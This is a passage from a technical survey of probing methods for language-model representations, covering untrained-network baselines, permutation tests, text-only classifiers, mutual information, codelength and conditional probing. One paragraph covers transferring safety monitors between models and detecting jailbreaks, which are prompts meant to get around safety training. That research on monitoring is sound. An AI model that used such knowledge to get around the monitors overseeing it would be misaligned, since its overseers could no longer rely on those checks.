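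With all the data, the probe on the trained network beats the lookup table by 21.5 points on supertags, and the probe on the untrained network beats it by 13.8. Random mixing of neighbouring words, combined with a probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, is therefore enough to produce almost two thirds of the improvement. With 1% of the data, the untrained network does worse than the lookup table on both tasks. For parts of speech, its contextual layers score 74.5%, while its own random starting vectors score 79.1%. The contextual vectors still contain information about neighbouring words, but the probe has too few examples to learn how to use that information, so it acts as noise.

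Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network memorizes combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. The probes did worse on every trained network than on the untrained ones. Zhang and Bowman conclude that untrained networks preserve their input better, and that trained networks do well on tagging because they have learned real syntactic features.

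The first conclusion follows from the results. The second is plausible, because the trained networks tag better even though neighbouring words are harder to identify from these networks' vectors. But a trained network might keep each neighbour's part of speech and discard the exact word. A probe would then identify neighbouring words poorly but could still tag well from their parts of speech. This would be a variant of Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis.

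Zhang and Bowman did not report separate scores for words the probe had seen in training and words it had not. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's later experiment suggests that this distinction also matters, since BERT's lead over its random copy more than doubled when they removed the tags that a probe could memorize. Abundant labels and familiar test words both help the untrained network because they make memorization more useful.

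Training can also lower a probing score. Zhang and Bowman trained one of their networks on a million sentences to predict the next sentence from the current one. A probe on its second layer tagged 44.3% of words correctly, compared with 90.5% for the same layer of an untrained network. The training had evidently made the individual words hard to recover. A network can therefore score below the untrained baseline and still have learned a great deal about something else.

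### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau and colleagues used trained word vectors in their untrained encoders, so only the layers above were random. The table compares three sources of sentence vectors on the ten SentEval tasks, with figures in percentages. The untrained encoder has the same design as the translation encoder, a recurrent network that takes the largest value of each vector component across all positions in the sentence.

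| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentLen | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
| WC | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| TreeDepth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
| TopConst | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| BShift | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| SubjNum | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| ObjNum | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| SOMO | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| CoordInv | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |

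Training on translation raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on detecting swapped words (BShift) and 0.1 on detecting replaced words (SOMO), and lowered it by almost 33 points on word content (WC). The clearest gains were on phrase structure (TopConst), clause order (CoordInv) and the object's grammatical number (ObjNum).

The SOMO result is the hardest to explain. Averaged word vectors barely beat chance, and knowing each word's position shouldn't help, because the replaced word can be anywhere. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the network's design has other useful biases. They also compared the untrained encoder with human judges on some of the same sentences, 48% of which were intact. The judges accepted 62%, while a probe on the encoder classified 83% as altered, and the researchers saw no clear reason why it rejected acceptable originals. With those proportions, the probe could have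 been right on at most 69% of the sentences, less than its 73.3% on the full test set, so the sample may not be typical. Without the untrained encoder's score, researchers could easily take the translation encoder's 73.4% as evidence that it detects nonsense.

The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on the network's design. On TopConst, three translation encoders of different designs scored almost the same, between 81.7% and 82.2%. Their untrained versions scored 76.3%, 71.8% and 47.5%, so training appeared to contribute 5.5, 10.4 or 34.2 points. Most of the variation in these gaps comes from how much of the input each design preserves when its weights are random, so subtracting an untrained score isn't a fair way to rank networks of different designs.

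### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had run many tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

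Its first example is a BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers averaged its vectors over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. This is expected, because about 30 out of 600 irrelevant directions will pass by luck. A standard correction for multiple tests removes them.

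A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. It may have done so because an average of random word vectors still contains a rough record of which words occurred, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment. Here, a probe on the untrained BERT works much like a text-only classifier given a compressed list of the words.

To take this into account, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test against many random networks. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on B randomized copies of the network and counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

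p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, when no copy matches the trained network.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the margin over the copies increased in the later layers.

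An invented example shows how the same score can give different results against different baselines. Suppose a probe on trained BERT classifies 78% of 1,000 balanced sentences correctly. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 points. The effect size Z, the distance from the baseline in standard deviations, is then about 18. If probes on the 100 random copies average 72%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the effect size drops to 6/4, or 1.5. It drops because the copies' average is much closer to 78% than chance is, and because their scores vary more than guesses would. If 7 of the copies reach 78%, the p-value is 8/101, or 0.08, which is not significant.

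If BERT fails this test, the probe's lead over chance isn't evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained network could be better than a typical random copy by a margin too small to establish with 1,000 sentences.

The second experiment used part-of-speech tags for 500 sentences. Probes on all layers did well compared with always choosing the most common tag, but only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies, and the effect sizes were much smaller. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of this information is available from the words themselves, and random layers preserve it.

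How many random copies a study needs depends on how much their scores vary and how many layers it tests. Zhang and Bowman used only two, but two were probably enough because their scores with the full training data never differed by more than 0.2 points, far less than the gaps of 3 and 8 points they were compared with. For a study that tests all 12 layers of BERT, even 100 copies may be too few. The simplest correction requires a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which is possible only with at least 239 copies. The paper says that full randomization leaves no dead salmons "by design", but up to one random network in twenty will still pass a test at the 5% level.

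The paper also lists other ways to build a null, such as randomizing one block of layers, using a partly trained network or applying a random rotation to the vectors. A rotation doesn't work as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the general form of this argument. If an invertible linear map g changes every vector h into g(h), then for any probe f on the old vectors, the probe f(g⁻¹(·)) on the new vectors gives every input the same score. A rotation could still be a useful null for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them together.

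### Where places are on the map

Pythia-160m, a small language model, passed the test in a study of location. The study trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the model's vectors for the names of places around the world. Its 100 random copies of the model kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the transformer layers.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. This may be partly because names carry regional clues, such as "San" at the beginning or "-ville" at the end. Random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above this random-layer baseline. The effect is still large, but much smaller than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

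*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry already in its embeddings. However, the random layers had damaged that geometry, so the trained layers could beat them without improving on the embeddings. If the random copies' R² had a standard deviation of 0.002, a lead of 25 standard deviations would put the final layer's R² at 0.43, below the embeddings' 0.45. With a standard deviation of 0.004, it would be 0.48. The result shows that the trained layers preserve location information better than random ones. Showing that they add to this information would require comparing the final layer's R² with the embeddings' 0.45.

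The multilingual models showed the same pattern. The probe scored 80% on mBERT's embeddings alone and 73.5% when it also received random layers. When only the layers are random, the embedding layer can be the stricter baseline, so a study should report both baselines.

### Word-frequency classifiers

The most common text-only baseline uses TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a text as a list of word counts and gives rare words more weight than common ones. In its basic form, the value for a word is

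count in the text × ln(N/n)

where N is the number of texts in the training data and n is the number that contain the word. In 1,600 texts, a word that occurs in 1,200 of them has a weight of only 0.29, while one that occurs in 40 has a weight of 3.69. A linear classifier then learns how strongly each word points to each label. It knows nothing about word order unless the experimenter also counts pairs of words.

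*Structured but Silent*, the 2026 study of which capabilities a user's request calls for, tests such classifiers on text designed to mislead them. Its probes make three yes-or-no predictions about a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the outside world. Each of the 220 misleading queries contains wording that suggests the wrong answer for one of these. In one query, the user states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The report's title suggests checking live inventory, but the answer is already in the query.

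The table gives percent accuracy on the question each query targets, for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and for three baselines. The character-based classifier uses short strings of letters as well as word counts. The last baseline uses sentence vectors from E5, a neural network independent of Llama, rather than word counts.

| Question | Probe, ordinary test | Probe, misleading | Words | Words and characters | E5 vectors |
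| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside information | 97.28 | 72.73 | 61.04 | 64.94 | 55.84 |
| Processing | 97.28 | 67.14 | 44.29 | 44.29 | 55.71 |
| Change in the world | 99.24 | 97.26 | 79.45 | 76.71 | 75.34 |
| All 220 queries | – | 79.09 | 61.82 | 62.27 | 62.27 |

The probes lead every baseline by about 17 points overall, which is good evidence that they use more than the word patterns available to these classifiers. But the misleading wording still affected them. Their error rate rose from under 3% to 27% on outside information, and it rose to 33% on processing. They were robust only on changes in the world, and the labels for that property depend on the literal verbs in the request. "Book a hotel" counts as a change and "find a hotel" does not, whatever the user intends to do next. The probes therefore did best on the property that depends most directly on particular words.

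The way the researchers built the set may also favour the probes. GPT-5 wrote the queries, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers and checked them for ambiguity. *Structured but Silent* keeps only queries that passed, so the set probably contains few that are hard for a large language model. No similar filter removed queries that were unfair to a word counter, though the researchers finalised the set before testing either method.

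Text-only baselines are especially important when researchers transfer a detector from one model to another. Lee and Kondor move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without Mistral labels, by aligning the parts of the two models' vectors that the monitors can read. An imperfect alignment can lower accuracy, but a text classifier needs no alignment because its input is the prompt, which is the same for both models. A text classifier that detects jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) better than a transferred monitor is the better choice for that task, but it might not beat a probe trained directly on Mistral's vectors.

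### What a lead or a tie can establish

A probe on a trained network may outperform one on an untrained network because training has taught the network about words, even if it has learned nothing about sentences. Trained embeddings tend to place "walked" and "jogged" close together because the words occur in similar contexts. A probe that saw "walked" but not "jogged" in training can then label "jogged" correctly. Random embeddings lack this similarity. The later layers may therefore have contributed nothing to the higher accuracy, and comparing the probe with one on the embedding layer would show whether they did.

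A probe's lead over a text-only classifier is more convincing when the classifier is strong. The model computes its vectors from the text, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks, and a sufficiently powerful text classifier with enough data could match any probe. Beating TF-IDF rules out an explanation based on word counts, but the probe could still be using word order, topic or some other property that varies with the label. For the 247 grammatical tasks, the character-level network is a more convincing baseline because it processes the whole sentence in order and has about as many trainable weights as the probe.

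Similar scores from trained and untrained encoders are also ambiguous. On the tense task, the untrained encoder scored 89.2% and the translation encoder scored 90.5%. Both scores were above the estimated ceiling of 85%, so a better representation of tense might not have produced a better score.

Two methods can also have the same accuracy but get different examples right. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each label 80 of 100 sentences correctly, and 65 of these are the same sentences. Each is then right on 15 that the other gets wrong, so at least one of them is right on 95. The model's vectors would make something accessible that the text classifier missed, despite the equal scores. Researchers can check for this with conditional probing, which gives a probe both the baseline's features and the model's vectors. A combined score of 80% would be much better evidence than the tie alone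 that the vectors add nothing this kind of probe can use.

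## Measuring how easily a probe extracts a property

In 2020, researchers used information theory to study what probing can reveal about a model if its vectors contain no information that the text lacks. Some concluded that it reveals very little, while others argued that researchers should directly measure how easily a probe can extract a property, since this differs between representations.

### Entropy and mutual information

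Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a label is. If a label T takes each value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half the words in a dataset are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy of the labels is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If 90% are nouns and the rest are verbs, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "noun" would usually be right.

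Now suppose that the words are evenly divided and that a representation R contains a single feature, which indicates the right class 90% of the time. Reading the feature leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, written H(T | R). The mutual information between the label and the representation is the amount by which the uncertainty falls:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here it is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

### The case for the most powerful probe

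Pimentel and colleagues start from the premise that the purpose of probing is to estimate this mutual information. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to estimate H(T | R) by training a probe. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that it gives to the right label, and

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. In the example, a mediocre probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would give an estimated mutual information of 0.40 bits, which is 0.13 bits too low. Apart from sampling error, a probe can only underestimate the information, so the best estimate comes from the best probe, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has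 just learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy.

Their second premise is the data-processing inequality, which means that computation can't add information. Since the model computes R from the sentence S, I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). The third is that no two sentences produce the same vectors. If so, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, which must then contain at least as much information as the sentence does. The two amounts are therefore equal, so researchers know before any experiment that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence. On this definition, Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in the vectors "nonsensical".

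They assumed the third premise without proving it for trained models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token vectors in GPT-style transformers. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. From GPT-2's vectors at every position, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

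The proof doesn't cover BERT. In a GPT-style model, a word's vector contains nothing about later words, so "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", and that vector doesn't show whether the word is a noun or a verb. But the proof does cover networks with random weights, so mutual information can't distinguish a trained transformer from an untrained one, a difference researchers often most want to know about.

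### What BERT adds to a single word's vector

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates, and proposed control functions. A control function c deliberately removes information from a representation. Theirs replaced a word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word type. One version used fastText, an older method that gives each word a single pretrained vector. The other, labelled one-hot, learned a vector for each word type together with the probe. The gain is the information that this replacement destroys:

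gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They measured it for multilingual BERT in 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows some of their results, in bits.

| Task and language | H(T) | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
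| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages for part of speech, but in all 11 for dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object". Pimentel and colleagues stress that the gain for dependency labels was at most 12%. That percentage understates BERT's contribution because it divides the gain by the total entropy, most of which the word alone removes. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the dependency label and BERT leaves 0.45, so context removes more than half of the uncertainty left by the word alone.

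The negative gains are impossible in theory, because BERT's vector determines the word type and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning this mapping from a limited treebank. Even the best of 50 large probes gave a result that depended on how hard the information was to extract, so it did not measure mutual information.

### The encrypted sentence

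*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an intercepted message. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plain text. The plain text has the same mutual information with the plans, but is far more useful to anyone with limited computation.

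Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use the same decryption example to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the mathematics but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They argue that BERT is useful if it makes a property more accessible, as decryption does. The two groups partly agree, since Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't attempt one.

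Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the earlier equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation, which raises I(T; R), or from a probe that has learned the task well, which lowers KL. The distinction is valid, but a probe still can't succeed without the information. KL can't fall below zero, so I(T; R) limits how low the cross-entropy can go.

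Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions favour the same probes. Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's task, where each word type keeps its label, so a vector that identifies the word also contains information about the label. In the experiments, which covered more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria were only weakly correlated, with Spearman correlations of 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this low more plausibly mean that all of these criteria rank probes differently.

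### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure of the effort a probe needs to extract a property. In its hypothetical setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with 0.87 takes 0.2 bits and one with 0.01 takes 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes add many bits to the message.

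The receiver has no trained probe at the start, and the total has to include the cost of producing one. In the online code, the two sides agree beforehand on the probe's design, its starting weights and how to train it. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on this block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They train a new probe on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. If the first block has t₁ labels, the codelength is

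L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ qⱼ

where the sum runs over every later label j, and qⱼ is the probability that the probe trained on the earlier blocks gives to the right label.

In the invented example below, a sender transmits 1,600 noun-or-verb labels with the help of representation A or representation B. By the end, the probes on A and B need the same number of bits per label. Suppose they also reach the same accuracy, 95%.

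| Labels sent | Probe's training data | A, bits per label | A, total bits | B, bits per label | B, total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | None | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | First 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 | 160 |
| All | | | 430 | | 715 |

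An ordinary probing experiment would show a tie between A and B. Their codelengths differ by 285 bits because the probe on A learns from a few hundred labels what the probe on B learns from 800. Researchers often divide the uniform codelength, here 1,600 bits, by the probe's codelength to get a compression score, which is 3.7 for A and 2.2 for B.

Zhang and Bowman reduced the probe's training data to separate trained networks from untrained ones, and Hewitt and Liang shrank the probe to reduce memorization. Voita and Titov regard both as indirect ways of measuring effort. Their online codelength accounts for the amount of data by adding up the results for every amount. To account for probe size, they used a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution for the weights, and training minimizes the total number of bits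 needed to describe the weights relative to this prior and to transmit the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits, and training removes units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels.

### Real tags, random tags and untrained layers

Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. They used ELMo and an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table lists online codelengths in thousands of bits.

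| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the first contextual layer, accuracy differed by less than six points between real and random tags, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. The variational code gave similar results, and on the same layer it pruned the probe's hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

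Probes trained on the starting word vectors predict random tags more accurately than real ones, and Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gives the wrong result here. But each word type has only one starting vector, which fully determines its random tag but not always its real one. The random tags are therefore more predictable once a probe has learned them, but they are also harder to learn, and only codelength reflects that difficulty.

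Voita and Titov then compared trained ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random layers above them. The table shows four of their seven tasks, with results from the first contextual layer. Codelengths are again for the online code, in thousands of bits, but the datasets differ from those above.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random layers | Codelength, trained | Codelength, random layers | Codelength, word vectors only |
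| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Dependency label | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |

The codelengths separate the trained and random networks clearly, but part of their apparent improvement over accuracy arises because differences between accuracies near 100% look small. For part of speech, random layers increase the codelength by about half, while accuracy falls only from 97.8% to 95.7%, even though the error rate nearly doubles. Comparing the layers with the word vectors is more informative. For types of phrase, the trained layer saves 579,000 bits relative to the word vectors and the random layer only 68,000, so almost all of the saving comes from training. For part of speech, the random layer achieves more than 60% of the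 trained layer's saving. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the random layer gives a longer code than the word vectors.

### Is codelength more stable than accuracy?

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random tags with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. With the starting word vectors, accuracy was higher on random tags for eight probes and on real tags for the other two. Codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten probes, and it always ranked the first contextual layer above the second. The ranking by accuracy depended on the random seed. The first and second layers scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

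Codelength therefore gave more stable rankings, but its values still depended on the probe, so codelengths are comparable only when they come from the same probe design. On the first contextual layer, the online codelength of the random tags ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits across probe designs. For the real tags, it ranged only from 87,000 to 96,000 bits, and accuracy also varied little, from 97.5% to 97.8%.

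The size of the dataset can even change how layers rank. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, calculated codelengths for ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tags. The starting word vectors had the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, when the first contextual layer had the shortest. On a small dataset, codelength depends mostly on what a probe can learn quickly, and a probe can quickly learn a word's usual tag.

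Dividing by the uniform codelength doesn't solve this. If the invented example continued to 100,000 labels at 0.20 bits each, the compression scores would be 4.97 for A and 4.90 for B, which barely reflects the large difference in effort.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. Their surplus description length adds up only the cost above the target:

surplus = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

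where L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples. With a target of 0.20 bits, the surplus in the invented example is 110 bits for A and 395 for B, and more data wouldn't change either figure. A simpler version counts the examples needed to reach the target. ELMo's first layer reached a loss of 0.1 (in natural-log units) with about 238,000 examples and its second with about 475,000, while the word vectors never reached it. When there is too little data to reach the target, the method reports only a lower bound. The experimenter still has to choose the target and the probe.

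### Usable information

Xu and colleagues put the choice of probe into the definition of information. They define a predictive family V, which is the set of functions that the probe may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve, and the usable information is the amount by which the representation lowers it:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

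If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If the property is numerical and V is the family of linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, V-information equals R² times the property's variance.

Computation can increase usable information, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network makes a property accessible. In the earlier example, a noun is plural exactly when two numbers in its vector have the same sign. If the numbers are independent and symmetric around zero, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero. A later layer that multiplies the two numbers adds no mutual information, but it raises the usable information to 1 bit because the product is positive exactly when the noun is plural.

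Usable information does not account for how many examples a probe needs to find the best function in the family. Codelength does, so two representations can have the same usable information and different codelengths, as A and B would with unlimited data. Neither measure determines which family to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and say researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory.

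### What a representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what a representation contributes. Hewitt and colleagues imagine vectors that encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. A probe on these vectors would score worse than a baseline probe on the word's identity, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative, even though the vectors provide information that the word's identity doesn't.

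Their conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B joined to the representation. The difference between the two estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

The representation no longer loses credit for information already in the baseline. In the table, the baseline is ELMo's starting word vectors, the probes are linear, and the figures are in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, first layer | Subtraction, second layer | Conditional, first layer | Conditional, second layer |
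| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

ELMo's first layer did better than its second on part of speech by accuracy and codelength, but worse by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's advantage came from easier access to word identity. Conditional probing partly supports them, since the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits but doesn't reverse. Such a small lead may not mean much, because the estimates contain errors of about 0.01 bits. For sentiment, the conditional figure is 0.01 bits lower than the simple difference, though in theory it can't be lower.

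On RoBERTa, the simple difference suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. With conditional probing, the information not available from the starting vectors persisted into deeper layers. The decline came from information that the starting vectors already contained.

Conditional probing can mislead researchers when they compare datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the best prediction can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the conditional gain in R² for one statistical quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that any probe could have gained fell by a similar amount, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the lower gain need not mean that the representation had deteriorated.

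Garg therefore places each score between a floor, which simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the same quantity, the probe's R² on the vectors alone fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82. With real text, the ceiling is unknown, and underestimating it makes the share look too high. The floor is easier to estimate. Garg calculated one from the input text for four well-known claims about what language models represent, including geography and truth. Some of the claims held up, while the input text largely explained others.

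### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity, departing from earlier advice to use the best probe regardless of complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the stepped line through the optimal probes, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the plot in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and there are two optimal probes, one with complexity 0.2 and 80% accuracy and the other with complexity 0.5 and 90% accuracy. The area is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69.

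The result depends on the measure of complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels among individual tokens, rather than word types as in a control task, and measured accuracy on the training data.

The part-of-speech results are a problem for the view that simple probes are better. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either fastText or one-hot vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT's vectors at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. Very simple probes can use little more than word identity, which one-hot vectors provide directly. The one-hot vectors may also have had an unfair advantage, because only they changed during training and the norm of the probe's weight matrix doesn't count those changes.

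Pimentel and colleagues argue that tagging and dependency labeling leave contextual vectors little room to help, because a dictionary that stores labels from the training data already gets 86% of English tags and 68% of dependency labels right. They propose having the probe reconstruct the whole dependency tree instead. On this task, the hypervolume for English was 0.57 with BERT, 0.40 with fastText and 0.32 with one-hot vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT (0.27 against 0.25), but the Marathi treebank has only about 3,000 words of training data.

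Variational codelength has been criticized because its result depends on the prior for the weights, and an experimenter can choose a prior that favours certain probes. Online codelength needs no such prior, but the experimenter still chooses how to design and train the probe and where to divide the data.

### Probes of different complexity in recent work

Recent papers still use codelength. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression scores for phonological features, which describe speech sounds. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses codelength because accuracy depends heavily on the probe's settings.

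*PolyPythias* (2025) tracks codelength and F1, an accuracy measure, through repeated training runs of language models of several sizes. Its codelength ratio compares a probe's codelength on the model's vectors with that of a random baseline, and lower values mean easier extraction. For properties such as part of speech and syntactic dependencies, the ratio began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and settled after about 10,000. F1 followed a similar course, so in this case the two measures gave similar estimates of when the models learned these properties.

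Researchers have also applied usable information beyond grammar. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures how easily the correct answer to a prompt can be predicted from each layer of a large language model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses conditional usable information to compare representations.

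Researchers still don't agree on how complex a probe should be. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and being cautious when an MLP succeeds but a linear probe fails. They warn that a highly nonlinear probe may construct a property from random noise. If the noise is unrelated to the text, the data-processing inequality rules this out on new sentences. But a probe can construct a property from the vectors of a randomly initialized network, because those vectors still identify the sentence.

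*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes the opposite risk, that a linear probe will miss structure. It describes a nonlinear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Lee and Kondor accept that some properties need nonlinear probes and ask which families of nonlinear probes researchers can justify. They look for families that remain suitable when a network represents the same information in different coordinates.

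The choice of probe can greatly change the result, as an experiment on models of atoms and molecules shows. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used linear regression to remove a material's chemical composition from the models' vectors, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an R² of about zero, while gradient-boosted trees, a powerful nonlinear method, reached 0.68 to 0.95. The paper concludes that the trees inflated the score and recommends linear probes for such tests. But the trees could succeed only because the vectors still contained composition in a nonlinear form, so their high score also shows that linear regression had not removed all of it.

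## Replacing the words while keeping the syntax

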